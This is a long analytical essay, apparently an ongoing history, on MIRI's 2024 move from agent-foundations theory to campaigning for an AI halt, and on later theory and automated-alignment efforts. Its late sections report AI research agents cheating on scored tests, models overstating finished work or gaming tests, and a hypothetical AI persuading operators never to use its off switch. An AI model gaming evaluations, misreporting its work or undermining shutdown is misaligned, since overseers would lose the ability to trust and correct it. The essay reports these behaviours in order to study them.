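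Yudkowsky raised a similar problem in 2013, when he argued that economic growth would speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. Enhancing human intelligence could instead favor friendly AI if alignment depends more on difficult ideas than ordinary AI research does. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, gives this as one of his main reasons for optimism. He also expects some very intelligent AI researchers to see the danger and stop. But many gifted people work at AI companies today despite public warnings, so a lack of intelligence may not be what keeps them there.

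People also disagree about whether enhanced people would be trustworthy. One reader of the overview argued that raising intelligence while preserving values is the central problem of alignment and applies to humans too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people, unlike an AI system, would have ordinary human brains and emotions. They admit that such people might try to seize power, and propose to enhance them slowly, choose people who are visibly altruistic and put them in a well-designed institution. This reply is fairly convincing for someone slightly more able than Einstein, but becomes less so as the required ability rises, and Benson-Tilsen's target is much further from anything people have experience of.

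Selecting people for their character also fits poorly with his preferred method, because nobody can observe the altruism of an unborn child. He assumes that everyone would have access to the technology, and he considers it impractical and ethically fraught to restrict it to people judged to be good. An institution could still choose among the children once they were adults, but it could not control what the others did with their abilities.

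Some moral objections to enhancement don't depend on AI. A child can't consent to the choice of its genome. Several readers feared that only the rich would have access, and others objected to the subject's association with eugenics. With brain emulation, the fear is that whoever owned the computer would have complete power over the person running on it. These disputes could drive some allies away from the campaign for a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that people who reject enhancement can still join them in demanding the halt, and they leave the argument about what comes next until later.

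### Theory as evidence for stopping

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in another footnote to the update. She accepted that MIRI could help with communications and policy in the short term, but thought that over a longer period its comparative advantage was research. MIRI had spent a decade studying agents and had little experience of influencing governments, so policy could be the most valuable work in general without being the best work for MIRI.

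She wanted MIRI's researchers to change course and support regulation, both with experiments and with theoretical frameworks that drew on agent foundations. Regulators needed to know, for example, what they could measure to tell whether an AI system was safe enough. She thought the public debate had plenty of philosophical argument but too little technical evidence that could convince scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from persuading them than from major regulation within the next one to three years.

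MIRI partly followed her advice. It set up a technical governance team to study how governments could define, monitor and enforce limits on AI. The team was also to examine the weaknesses of existing proposals, including AI companies' own safety policies. It began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI planned to expand it to five to eight people by the end of 2024. But in June 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, which worked on its older theoretical research.

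A theory that tells engineers how to align a superintelligence has to be finished before they build one. Theory used to support a halt could help sooner. For example, a clear account of why a proposed safety method would fail could be useful next year if it persuades a regulator not to rely on that method. Barnett had already done work of this kind with Jeremy Gillen. According to Stewart, they argued that training powerful AI leads to misalignment and catastrophe by default unless there are fundamental advances. Their report can be useful without offering a solution, but only if it convinces people who would lose money if they acted on it.

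Anthropic had described a similar role for technical research in March 2023, in *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company planned for easy, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, without claiming to know how hard alignment was. In the most pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic's task would then be to gather as much evidence of this as possible and warn the world, so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. In a slightly less pessimistic one, AI progress would stop while safety research continued.

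Anthropic and MIRI agreed in principle that development of advanced AI should stop if alignment is hopelessly hard. MIRI thought there was already enough evidence to stop, whereas Anthropic wanted to gather more while building advanced systems itself. Anthropic also warned that even if alignment is hopelessly hard, it might look easy until very powerful systems exist. The evidence that would justify stopping could then arrive too late, and a company that earns money from these systems has a reason to keep waiting for it. MIRI has the opposite bias, since it has staked its reputation on AI being dangerous.

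Theorists may also struggle to supply the proof. A few researchers' failure to solve a problem is only weak evidence that a larger group would fail too. A mathematical proof that some safety method can't work would be stronger evidence, but only if its assumptions fit the systems that companies build. The inspector's problem in *Embedded Agency*, for example, concerns arbitrary programs. To persuade an AI company, theorists would need results about trained networks, and they would probably need experiments to get them. Thiergart recommended something close to this.

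## 2024: MIRI parts with its agent foundations team

On 14 June 2024, five months after announcing its new strategy, MIRI announced in its newsletter that the members of its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Agent foundations was MIRI's oldest line of technical research. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation. As AI advanced, they had grown increasingly doubtful that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and they had turned to other priorities.

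MIRI's senior leaders considered two ways to keep the team. One was to give it a new focus, which they did not specify. The other was to make it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, so that MIRI would receive and administer donations for it and the group would not need a charity of its own. MIRI already did this for AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop. Donors would have given money specifically for the theorists, and MIRI would not have had to pay them from its own funds. The leaders decided that parting made the most sense. They praised the team's work and thanked its members for many years of service.

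MIRI continued to do some research. The same newsletter reported that its technical governance team had commented on draft documents about AI risk from NIST, the American standards agency, and on a framework proposed by four senators. This work also has a deadline, but it is the end of a consultation, and a few people can meet it in weeks.

### How much the calendar explains

MIRI's explanation was about time, but its forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive had not changed much. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, wrote in another discussion that in 2016 and 2017 various people there had settled on median dates between 2030 and 2040. Those dates had since moved a little in both directions. Even with an unchanged forecast, though, less time remained by 2024. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2035 throughout would have had 18 years left in 2017 and 11 in 2024.

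Whether those seven years matter depends on how hard alignment is. In the earlier model with a fixed deadline, if theory needs a median of 200 years of work at the field's present rate, doubling the field adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance of success with 18 years left, but only 1.2 points with 11. If the median is 20 years, doubling adds 26 points in both cases. (These figures ignore the work the field did in between.) So having less time left is a good reason to drop theory only for someone who already believes alignment needs far more time than there is. MIRI's leaders did believe this, but the newsletter gives no estimate of how many years the team's work would have needed, and no criterion for a significant result.

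One early commenter asked for a post-mortem of the agent foundations work, and another wanted one on the 2013 decision to turn to technical research. A post-mortem of the agent foundations work would have been easier to check than one of the programme MIRI gave up in 2020, because the agent foundations team had published much of its work.

The timing also doesn't explain why MIRI turned down fiscal sponsorship. If theory has a low marginal value, MIRI had a reason to spend its own money and its leaders' attention elsewhere, but a weaker reason to refuse to administer money that other people wanted to give. A sponsor does take on legal responsibility and paperwork, and it shares its reputation with the group. Those burdens may have been decisive, but they have little to do with how hard alignment is.

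### Demski's account

Abram Demski, who had written *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, described the change from the team's side in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted on LessWrong on 8 August 2024. He wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year taking part in the decision, then applying for grants and looking for work. When he posted, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

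Several people, some of them at MIRI, had told him he would do better to continue roughly as before than to switch to something else. An organisation can think a line of research is a poor use of its money and still think it is the best use of a particular person's talents, especially if he has spent years developing them.

Demski planned to continue mainly with what he called the Tiling Agents program. The name compares successive versions of an agent to tiles that repeat a pattern. The question is when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties. When a reader asked whether tiling meant something like accurate copying, Demski answered that only some properties have to carry over, so an AI system might keep whatever makes it safe and change everything else. He thought the hard part was getting an agent to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, rather than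 copying. The agent can't predict in detail what that thing will do, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the other's goals.

Demski hoped to find conditions under which AI systems will want to preserve their own safety as they change, and to learn when people are justified in trusting an AI system. Somebody will have to answer this sort of question before the kind of halt MIRI wants can end. But a theorem about when idealised agents can trust one another would still have to apply to the systems companies actually build, and he didn't claim to be close to that.

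He had also come to dislike the secrecy that MIRI adopted in 2018. Demski still thought some work, roughly the kind that could make AI dangerously capable, should stay private. But there had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers discovered something good enough, and he was never clear on what. He also thought secrecy significantly slowed research by cutting off feedback, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

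If he is right about feedback, MIRI's progress was slow partly because it worked in private. An estimate of how many years alignment would take at the present rate would then be too high for researchers who work in the open. The error is probably modest for agent foundations, where the best-known results were public anyway, but it could be larger for the programme that MIRI abandoned in 2020.

### Whether the theorists would do better elsewhere

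Like the commenter who thought the split would free both sides politically, another participant in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's newsletter came to welcome it. He had at first thought dropping the team was a very bad move and had drafted an open letter against it, partly because he wanted such research to be ready if AI systems became able to help with it.

Then he talked to the team and did not publish the letter. He concluded that the researchers would be healthier in an institution devoted to their subject, where they could raise and control their own money and choose their own problems. At MIRI they had been "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". He had spent some weeks helping them find a fiscal sponsor and thought this would probably work for most of them. They had not agreed on a leader or a research agenda, so he expected an umbrella organisation that hosted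 individuals at first, and hoped it would later become a proper team.

Another commenter questioned whether the researchers should try to agree on an agenda at all, preferring to support them individually, keep the administration well organised, and let any collaborations form on their own. The first commenter mostly accepted this. Letting people follow separate ideas seems sensible in a field with no agreed method, though a donor may find it harder to judge six individuals than one team with a plan.

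Demski's search for money shows how little support there was. He set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pay monthly, though he didn't expect it to become his main income. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of subscribers at the highest level to earn a salary. That level appears to have been $50 a month, so 200 subscribers would have brought in $10,000 a month, which another reader equated with a full-time researcher's pay. Demski added a $500 level, and somebody promptly signed up for it. Readers then told him to add levels of $1,000 and $5,000.

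Large AI companies were not an obvious place for the agent foundations team to go. MIRI's newsletter also reported that OpenAI, though very rich, had disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after launching it to solve alignment within four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had left and complained that it struggled to get computing power and that safety had fallen behind "shiny products".

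The harm done by the upheaval depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the whole field lost half a year of the ten before superintelligence. This is a high estimate, since only one team was affected. The lost time would lower the chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points if theory needs a median of 200 years, and by 1.6 points if it needs a median of 20. MIRI's leaders could therefore regard the disruption as trivial, while someone more hopeful about theory could regard it as one of the year's worst setbacks for alignment research.

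### What a pause would be for

The most direct challenge came from the reader who asked why MIRI would not fund the research that a pause is meant to allow. He understood why an organisation campaigning for a pause might not want to run a theory department, but was surprised that MIRI would not even sponsor one. Even if MIRI's plan was to pause and then leave alignment to people of enhanced intelligence, those people should inherit as much earlier work as possible. He also asked how Garrabrant and Demski were going to eat. (And he wondered whether an organisation that wants a global ban on research into machine intelligence should go on calling itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

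Bensinger, the staff member who answered, used a grid that separated alignment work from other work, and projects valuable with a pause from those valuable without one. MIRI was open to all four kinds of project if they were promising and either suited to MIRI or unlikely to happen elsewhere. He added that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, despite its leaders' lack of hope in agent foundations.

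The grid leaves open the possibility, raised by the reader, that theory that comes too late for a ten-year deadline could still be valuable given a pause, and Bensinger's rule would let MIRI fund it. But he left all four cells empty. When another participant asked what alignment work might belong in the grid, and how high the bar for "high" value was, nobody answered. Without examples, it is hard to tell whether MIRI's leaders doubted that any theory could be finished before a halt ended or only doubted this team's approach.

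Bensinger's condition about work that would not happen elsewhere also makes MIRI's decision depend on the theorists' prospects outside MIRI. MIRI could drop them with little loss to the world if they could easily find funding and another place to work, but otherwise it had more reason to keep them, provided that it found the research promising. Demski still had no funding when he posted in August.

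The model can be used to estimate roughly how much it helps to keep theory going until a halt begins. Suppose theory needs a median of 200 years, and a 30-year halt begins just before the ten years run out. A field that works throughout has 40 years and a 5.4% chance of success. If everybody stops now and resumes when the halt begins, the chance is 2.9%, or 1.9% if they then need five years to train new people. Losing the ten years before the halt removes only a quarter of the total time but nearly half of the chance, because someone this pessimistic expects the last few years of work to add more to the chance of success than the first few.

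These figures support the reader who wanted theory kept alive, if today's theory is of any use to whoever finishes the alignment work. But they have to be multiplied by the chance of a halt. If that chance is 5%, the difference between 5.4% and 1.9% shrinks to less than a fifth of a percentage point. MIRI could accept this calculation and still conclude that its staff would do more good by making a halt more likely.

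### Delay multiplied by insight

A different commenter wanted MIRI to argue more with technically informed critics. He also proposed maximising the delay multiplied by the rate of insight.

In the model, the chance of success depends on the rate of work multiplied by all the time before the deadline, not only the delay. The commenter's rule is otherwise close. With ten years left and a median of 200, one extra year adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success at the present rate and 0.30 points, six times as much, at double the rate. A 30-year halt extends the time from 10 years to 40, so it does exactly as much good as making the field four times as fast.

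The commenter thought it made sense to concentrate entirely on a pause only if the pause was going to be nearly complete and indefinite. But he saw no clear way to get such a pause unless far more people came to expect catastrophe. If only the United States shut down AI development, he expected countries such as the United Arab Emirates to recruit its researchers, and those who thought MIRI had no credibility to go gladly. A serious accident might change enough minds, but it was unclear to him that MIRI's advocacy would then make any difference.

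Another participant defended MIRI's priorities. He thought MIRI should speak first to policymakers and national security staff who had not yet formed firm opinions on AI, because their questions would matter most for policy and differed from those of LessWrong's readers. He suggested that, on MIRI's own view, helping policymakers understand alignment would do more for alignment than further conversations with specialists would. The commenter was not persuaded and doubted that policymakers' questions would lead anyone to a solution.

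In its communications strategy from the same year, MIRI came close to claiming the commenter's exception by saying that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown would prevent disaster. It was not campaigning for an extra year. But Bensinger, speaking for himself, did not think a pause could be a permanent solution, because restricting large collections of computer chips would lead people to put more effort into algorithms that need fewer of them. He thought a pause might gain quite a few decades with luck and well-designed laws. He therefore supported work on human enhancement, and "plausibly" on alignment, in parallel with the campaign.

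So there are two ways to count a halt. It might only give researchers more time, after which humanity faces superintelligence with whatever theory it has. Or it might last until the danger has passed for some other reason, in which case the halt itself saves people. The table compares these cases for a forecaster who expects theory to take a median of 200 years, assuming ten years left and a 5% chance of a halt.

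| | The halt gives 30 more years of research | The halt lasts and counts as survival |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the field's rate | adds 1.5 points | adds 0.9 points |
| Raising the chance of a halt from 5% to 6% | adds 0.05 points | adds 1.0 point |
| Rise in the chance of a halt that equals a doubling of the field | 29 points | 0.9 points |

If a halt only gives researchers more time, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth very little, because theory would probably still fail. The campaign would have to raise the probability from 5% to 34% to do as much good as doubling the field. If a halt counts as survival, raising its probability by one point is worth slightly more than doubling the field. Theory also loses some of its value in this case, because nobody needs it in the futures where the halt holds.

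MIRI's plan lies between the two. In the earlier example with enhanced researchers, a 30-year halt gave a 45% chance of success, so each percentage point added to the chance of a halt would add about 0.45 points to the chance of success, if the guess about the researchers' speed is right. MIRI's decision to put the halt ahead of theory therefore depends heavily on what happens after the halt begins. Pessimism about present-day theory can't settle this, and on its own it also lowers the estimated value of a halt, because it suggests people are less likely to use the time well.

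The table does not include costs. To double the field, donors would have to pay for twice as many theorists for ten years, or forty years if there is a halt, and find people good enough to double the progress. That might be cheap, since Soares had counted only three to six people doing this kind of work in 2022, but it might be impossible if the right people don't exist. Nobody has a good estimate of what it costs to make a worldwide halt one percentage point more likely, and a lasting halt must be harder to get than a thirty-year one.

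Bensinger explained why he expected a halt to be easier than alignment in a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the American government to lead in building superintelligence. Bensinger argued that aligning a superintelligence in a hurry would require several unknown scientific breakthroughs in a field that had been slow so far, and that people would have to get nearly every detail right. He compared this to opening a combination lock with thirty digits. A ban can be much cruder, since banning somewhat more than necessary does little harm. Governments also often ban things and copy one another's laws.

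This is a good argument against a government crash programme, but less clearly one against paying a few theorists, who don't need any government to behave well while they work. A ban can still work if it is imprecise about which systems it covers, but it is much more damaging if some countries don't obey it.

### Doubts about one approach and doubts about all of them

MIRI's decision also influenced people who had no connection with its budget. In a separate online discussion, somebody argued that its leaders' experience should count when others choose what to study. MIRI had been among the earliest funders of safety research, he wrote, and it had now stopped funding such research, although it had the money to continue. (This was an overstatement if Bensinger was right that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work.)

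The person he was answering agreed that the work MIRI used to fund probably wouldn't yield many useful results, but didn't extend this judgment to every theory of agents. He had hopes for Wentworth's natural abstractions and for three other subjects. Singular learning theory uses geometry to study which solutions a network tends to learn and how it moves between them. Computational mechanics studies what a system must track to predict its surroundings. Research on incomplete preferences examines agents that don't rank some of their options against each other, which might make them easier to correct or shut down. As far as he knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had considered only natural abstractions of these four. He also thought people should argue for a position and not just cite an organisation they trust.

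He was right that one team's slow progress is weak evidence about a different approach, particularly one that starts from trained networks. MIRI's leaders would answer that they doubt more than one team's methods. In his 2022 review, Soares faulted almost every approach he examined, though he valued natural abstractions despite his doubts. The newsletter's phrase "this type of work" does not show how broadly the leaders' pessimism applied.

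Even a small chance that some other approach is much quicker matters a great deal to the calculation. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% credence to a median of 200 years and 10% to a median of 20. With ten years left and no halt, doubling the field adds 3.4 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 0.9 if the forecaster is certain of the 200-year median. Three quarters of the 3.4-point gain comes from the 20-year median. The two medians would contribute equally if the forecaster gave the shorter one about 3.5% credence.

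A pessimist therefore can't ignore a small chance of being wrong, because most of the reason to fund theory may lie in the cases where the pessimist is mistaken. The commenter who proposed the rule about delay and insight also wrote that humanity's best hope was a flaw somewhere in MIRI's argument for doom. He thought MIRI should look for the flaw by talking to informed sceptics such as Matthew Barnett, who, the commenter roughly guessed, had put a hundred times more effort into engaging with MIRI than MIRI had with him. If the commenter was right, arguing with sceptics could change MIRI's estimate of how hard alignment is, and therefore what it ought to fund.

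The 3.4 points depend on two hopeful assumptions: that donors can find enough good theorists to double the rate of progress, and that whoever builds superintelligence will use the theory once it exists. Yudkowsky's warning against piling one hopeful assumption on another applies to these. If each has a 30% chance of being true and nothing is gained when either is false, the 3.4 points fall to about 0.3. His warning doesn't apply to giving the 20-year median a weight of 10%, since the calculation still includes the other 90%.

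The same reasoning would also lower the value of a halt. MIRI's preferred future depends on governments agreeing to a halt, enforcing it for decades and allowing human enhancement in the meantime. The enhanced people must then solve alignment and be trustworthy. Bensinger acknowledged the long odds, reporting that people at MIRI usually call their own plan a "massive longshot" and say humanity should not rely on it alone.

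## 2024 to 2026: whether theory could mature sooner

MIRI's former theorists had little money for most of the next two years. AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for a grant on behalf of several of them and received a fairly small one. In the spring of 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar near Prague, which about thirty people attended, with Demski among the mentors. The organisers think that alignment still lacks the right concepts and that work on today's tidy problems won't produce them, so they told participants not to aim for results within the month. AFFINE plans a second seminar for January and wants to add a longer fellowship and, eventually, a hub for new research organisations. That should produce more theorists, but it will take some years, which limits how much it helps if the deadline is close.

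Sequent, a much larger organisation, launched in June 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, started the nonprofit, and it soon became Resolution. Gillen then announced, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, that he, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would work there in the spirit of MIRI's old team. They have begun three projects. The first develops a theory of concepts that builds on Eisenstat's earlier work, Condensation, the second continues Demski's research on trust, and the third looks for better foundations for game theory.

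Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, took six weeks to decide on its $160 million grant to Resolution. Of this, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The agent foundations team has five members so far and Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, so the grant also pays for many other lines of research.

UK AISI also runs a fund for outside researchers, the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has 27 million pounds, and more than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants. Each grant is up to a million pounds, and occasionally more. OpenAI gave 7.5 million dollars, about a fifth of the money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers. UK AISI's three example projects are developing an AI system with as little agency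 as possible, an economic theory of how to control AI through incentives and information, and a more predictable method for training networks. All three involve theory, but none continues the work in *Embedded Agency*.

By 2026 funders were paying far more for alignment theory than when Demski opened his Patreon page. But Resolution admits that a shortage of experienced researchers limits how fast donors can spend, and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse, because it recruits the same people as everyone else. Its five agent theorists were all in the field already. MIRI's doubt that money alone could speed up the work therefore still looks reasonable. Gillen also shares much of MIRI's pessimism about time. He thinks his team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

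### How long Wentworth thinks he needs

Gillen gave no estimate in years, but John Wentworth, who works with David Lorell on natural abstractions, has come closer to giving one. During 2024 he and Lorell guessed that they would need to be three or four times as productive to be roughly on track. At the end of that year Wentworth thought that AI able to improve itself was two or three years away if OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1 and o3, could lead to it directly, and about ten years away if they could not.

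If "on track" means an even chance of finishing in ten years, the work would take the pair about 35 years at their 2024 pace. In the model from the section on 2013 to 2016, they would then have an 11% chance of finishing in ten years, and doubling their pace would raise it to 29%. Wentworth is therefore near the middle of the range where extra effort matters most if he has ten years. With only three years, the chance of finishing at the 2024 pace is 0.7%.

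He leaned towards the longer date, and expected that if that date was right, AI would probably go through another slump within a year or so. No slump came, and Resolution reports that AI coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025. That is some evidence for the shorter date.

### What natural latents prove

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) hopes that theory will help people understand agency and abstraction well enough to read the concepts inside a trained network reliably. They would then find a concept that makes a good target for the AI and point its problem-solving at that concept.

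The plan works only if an AI system and its makers use similar concepts to describe the world. Wentworth's standard example of why they might is a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their motion soon grows until only a few quantities remain predictable, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A superintelligence predicting the gas would have to use those same quantities, because the rest of the information is gone.

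His main mathematical result generalises this. Take two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a variable $\Lambda$ that summarises what they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell call $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is that once an observer knows $\Lambda$, learning about one part says nothing further about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

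The second is redundancy, which means that the observer can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

Now suppose that two very different minds summarise the same parts with their own variables, $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$, and that both variables meet both conditions. The first mind can calculate $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ or from $X_2$, and the two answers always agree. But once $\Lambda'$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two answers are independent as well. Independent quantities can only agree every time if neither of them varies. So $\Lambda'$ settles the value of $\Lambda$, and by the same argument $\Lambda$ settles the value of $\Lambda'$. The two minds hold the same information, however differently they store it. (This is the exact case. The published theory also covers conditions that hold only approximately, as they do for a real gas.)

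This is a theorem about minds that nobody has built yet, which is what agent foundations was supposed to provide. But it applies only where a natural latent exists, and it doesn't show that one exists for kindness or consent.

Wentworth says much is still missing from the theory. Natural latents describe which information has to pass between the parts of a system, but they explain little about how a mind should represent that information or about the laws that connect high-level quantities, such as the gas laws. He considers the other half of the problem, how a trained network comes to represent the structure of its surroundings, much more open. In 2025 he and Lorell were mostly looking for the next step after natural latents and did not know what it would look like.

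They have also tried to apply the theory. Around the start of 2024, they spent three or four months on an image editor meant to find natural latents inside an image-generating network, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. They tried the quickest method at every stage, and the result did not work very well. Wentworth later called the project a pretty major mistake, because they hadn't learned much from the failure either. They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, without notable results. He still thought the pair had achieved far more since 2020 than he would have expected of two people. Although the theory has advanced, it has not changed how anyone builds AI systems.

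### Other theorists' doubts

Readers of the 2025 update were less impressed. One thought that Wentworth should have worked up slowly from careful study of particular concepts, rather than going straight from a few examples to a grand theory. He also doubted that ideas such as love and humour would be natural for a mind built differently from a human one. Another guessed that people have already made at least ten thousand contributions as important as natural latents to the understanding of concepts, and that most of the work remains. He compared a formula for good concepts to a formula for a strong economy.

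This second reader also objected to the last step of the plan. He thinks values are spread messily through a mind, so giving it precise new ones may be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. He thinks it plausible that after at most a few centuries of philosophy and neuroscience, people could edit someone to be interested in a mathematics problem for ten minutes. Someone replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, and that the resulting plans aren't much worse than their real ones. This suggests that the ability to plan is somewhat separate from a person's goals, and an edit might redirect it.

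One theorist's guess implies a few decades of work, while another thinks something much smaller than alignment could take up to a few centuries. Since both know the subject well, their disagreement is a good reason to use a wide spread of difficulty in the model, and a wide spread favours funding theory.

Singular learning theory, which Wentworth thinks his own programme probably needs, has a similar gap between theory and practice. In its basic form it describes an ideal learner that compares every possible setting of a network. A commenter pointed out that real training only ever looks at settings close to the current one. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, nearby search will take a time that grows like $e^{1000c}$, for some constant $c$, which in practice means never. If the network can learn the same solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts,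 the time grows only like $e^{50c}$. So the ideal learner may settle on a solution that a real network will never find. (The commenter said he had not worked the mathematics out properly.)

Resolution aims for proofs about training methods under simplifying assumptions, and would then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't plan to prove that neural networks will be safe. It also says that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. But it expects that some ideas from agent foundations could improve ordinary language models before the full theory exists. If so, an incomplete theory would still have some value, and the model's all-or-nothing threshold undervalues the work.

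### What automated researchers have done

Theorists' own progress since 2024 gives little reason to shorten MIRI's estimate. The stronger reason is that AI systems have begun to do research themselves.

Resolution points to mathematics. Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades before a frontier AI model helped disprove the conjecture in 2026. Demski has reported that with Claude 4.8, an Anthropic model, he could for the first time keep going and making progress.

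The most detailed experiment on alignment itself is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). Chen and Kirchner work with Anthropic. They chose ten known faults of AI models, including flattery, deception and obeying harmful requests. For each fault, a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find ways to train it out of a small model of two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. It could then see the other agents' results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

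For each fault there were three to five tests, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The researchers combined these scores using the geometric mean. A method that achieved 90%, 90% and 1% on three tests would score 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%, and a method that made no improvement on one test would score zero. This discourages methods that fix one test and ignore the others. Agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of stronger models or use test data, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

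The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. For each fault, their leading method also beat the untrained model on another test they had not been told about, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to each spend up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven of these faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model, although failing to improve on a single test would be enough to prevent a score above zero.

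The comparison was tilted in the agents' favour because they tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. But five agents could work for two days for less than the cost of one human idea. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour, not counting the computer that trained the models, and a human cost 150.

Chen and colleagues caught an agent cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 recorded attempts, but nobody knows how much cheating went unnoticed. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others made training data that imitated the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules.

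None of this work was theoretical. The faults were already easy to measure, and the agents could use a score to check their progress within the hour. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" faults, and the paper contrasts these with problems that have no such score, such as uncovering a model's hidden knowledge.

A result from Chen and colleagues bears directly on whether theorists should prepare questions for AI systems to answer later. Agents that started with a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. However, people had already done the most important preparation by choosing the tests, and when the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not carry over to others. The agents needed people to state the problem well, though not to tell them how to solve it, and in agent foundations most of the work is stating the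 problem well.

### The hopeful case

Yudkowsky's serial-depth argument was that hiring more people near the deadline can't make up for a late start. AI help differs from hiring because it could shorten each step in a long chain of research, say from six months to a week. The argument therefore doesn't rule out doing decades of theory in a few years, provided that the AI can do every kind of step.

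Theory may also suit automated researchers better than experiments do. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", because a proof is a better guide to which of many automated projects are making real progress. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, however alien the system that wrote it. Using both proofs and experiments also gives researchers two ways to catch a mistake.

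Preparation then becomes more valuable. Suppose a theory needs 20 years at the present pace. Four of those go on finding the right questions and definitions, which only people can do, and 16 go on proofs, which AI systems can do ten times as fast. If people begin now, they finish the definitions in four years, the proofs take another 1.6, and the theory is ready well within ten years. If they wait until two years before the deadline, when AI help might be even better, they will still be working on the definitions when time runs out. This is what worried the participant who nearly published an open letter in 2024. (The example is too neat, because mathematicians often discover that a definition was wrong only when the proofs fail.)

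### Why a proof may not be enough

MIRI's main reason for doubt goes back to 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein thought it unsafe to hand such problems to AI systems before people knew exactly what to ask for. Suppose an AI proves that a design will stay safe through any number of self-modifications, where "safe" means it never disables its off switch. The proof could be valid even if the system talks its operators out of ever pressing the switch. A proof checker would accept it, because the mistake is in the definition of "safe".

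Few people who work on automation deny this. Resolution says choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that today's models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. Wentworth expects to hand some work to AI if time is short, but thinks people's ability to tell real progress from slop would then be the limit. So he plans to keep working on foundations until very late.

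Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the argument most carefully in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with a proof, and fuzzy if they can't. The most dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is reliably wrong. In alignment, these include deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one, and judging how much confidence evidence justifies when all of it rests on the same assumptions.

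Bowkis and colleagues criticise the plan to use each generation of AI to check that the next is safe. They think it could fail even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes. If proofs and experiments each let through one bad result in ten, and their errors are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both rely on the same bad definition, the second check adds nothing. Models already overstate what they have done when they can't complete a task. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

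Bowkis and colleagues also use the example of the nineteenth-century belief in the ether, but they draw a different lesson from it than the hopeful LessWrong reader did in 2024. Physicists recovered from that mistake because they could test the idea and survive being wrong. Developers who deploy a misaligned superintelligence because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get a chance to correct the error.

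Two of the four people who wrote this, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, went on to help found Resolution, which is betting on automated research. This is consistent with their view that automation could fail in ways that are hard to see, because they also think that, with a few years left, it is still among the better options. Resolution says it isn't confident automation will work in time.

### When the deadline speeds up too

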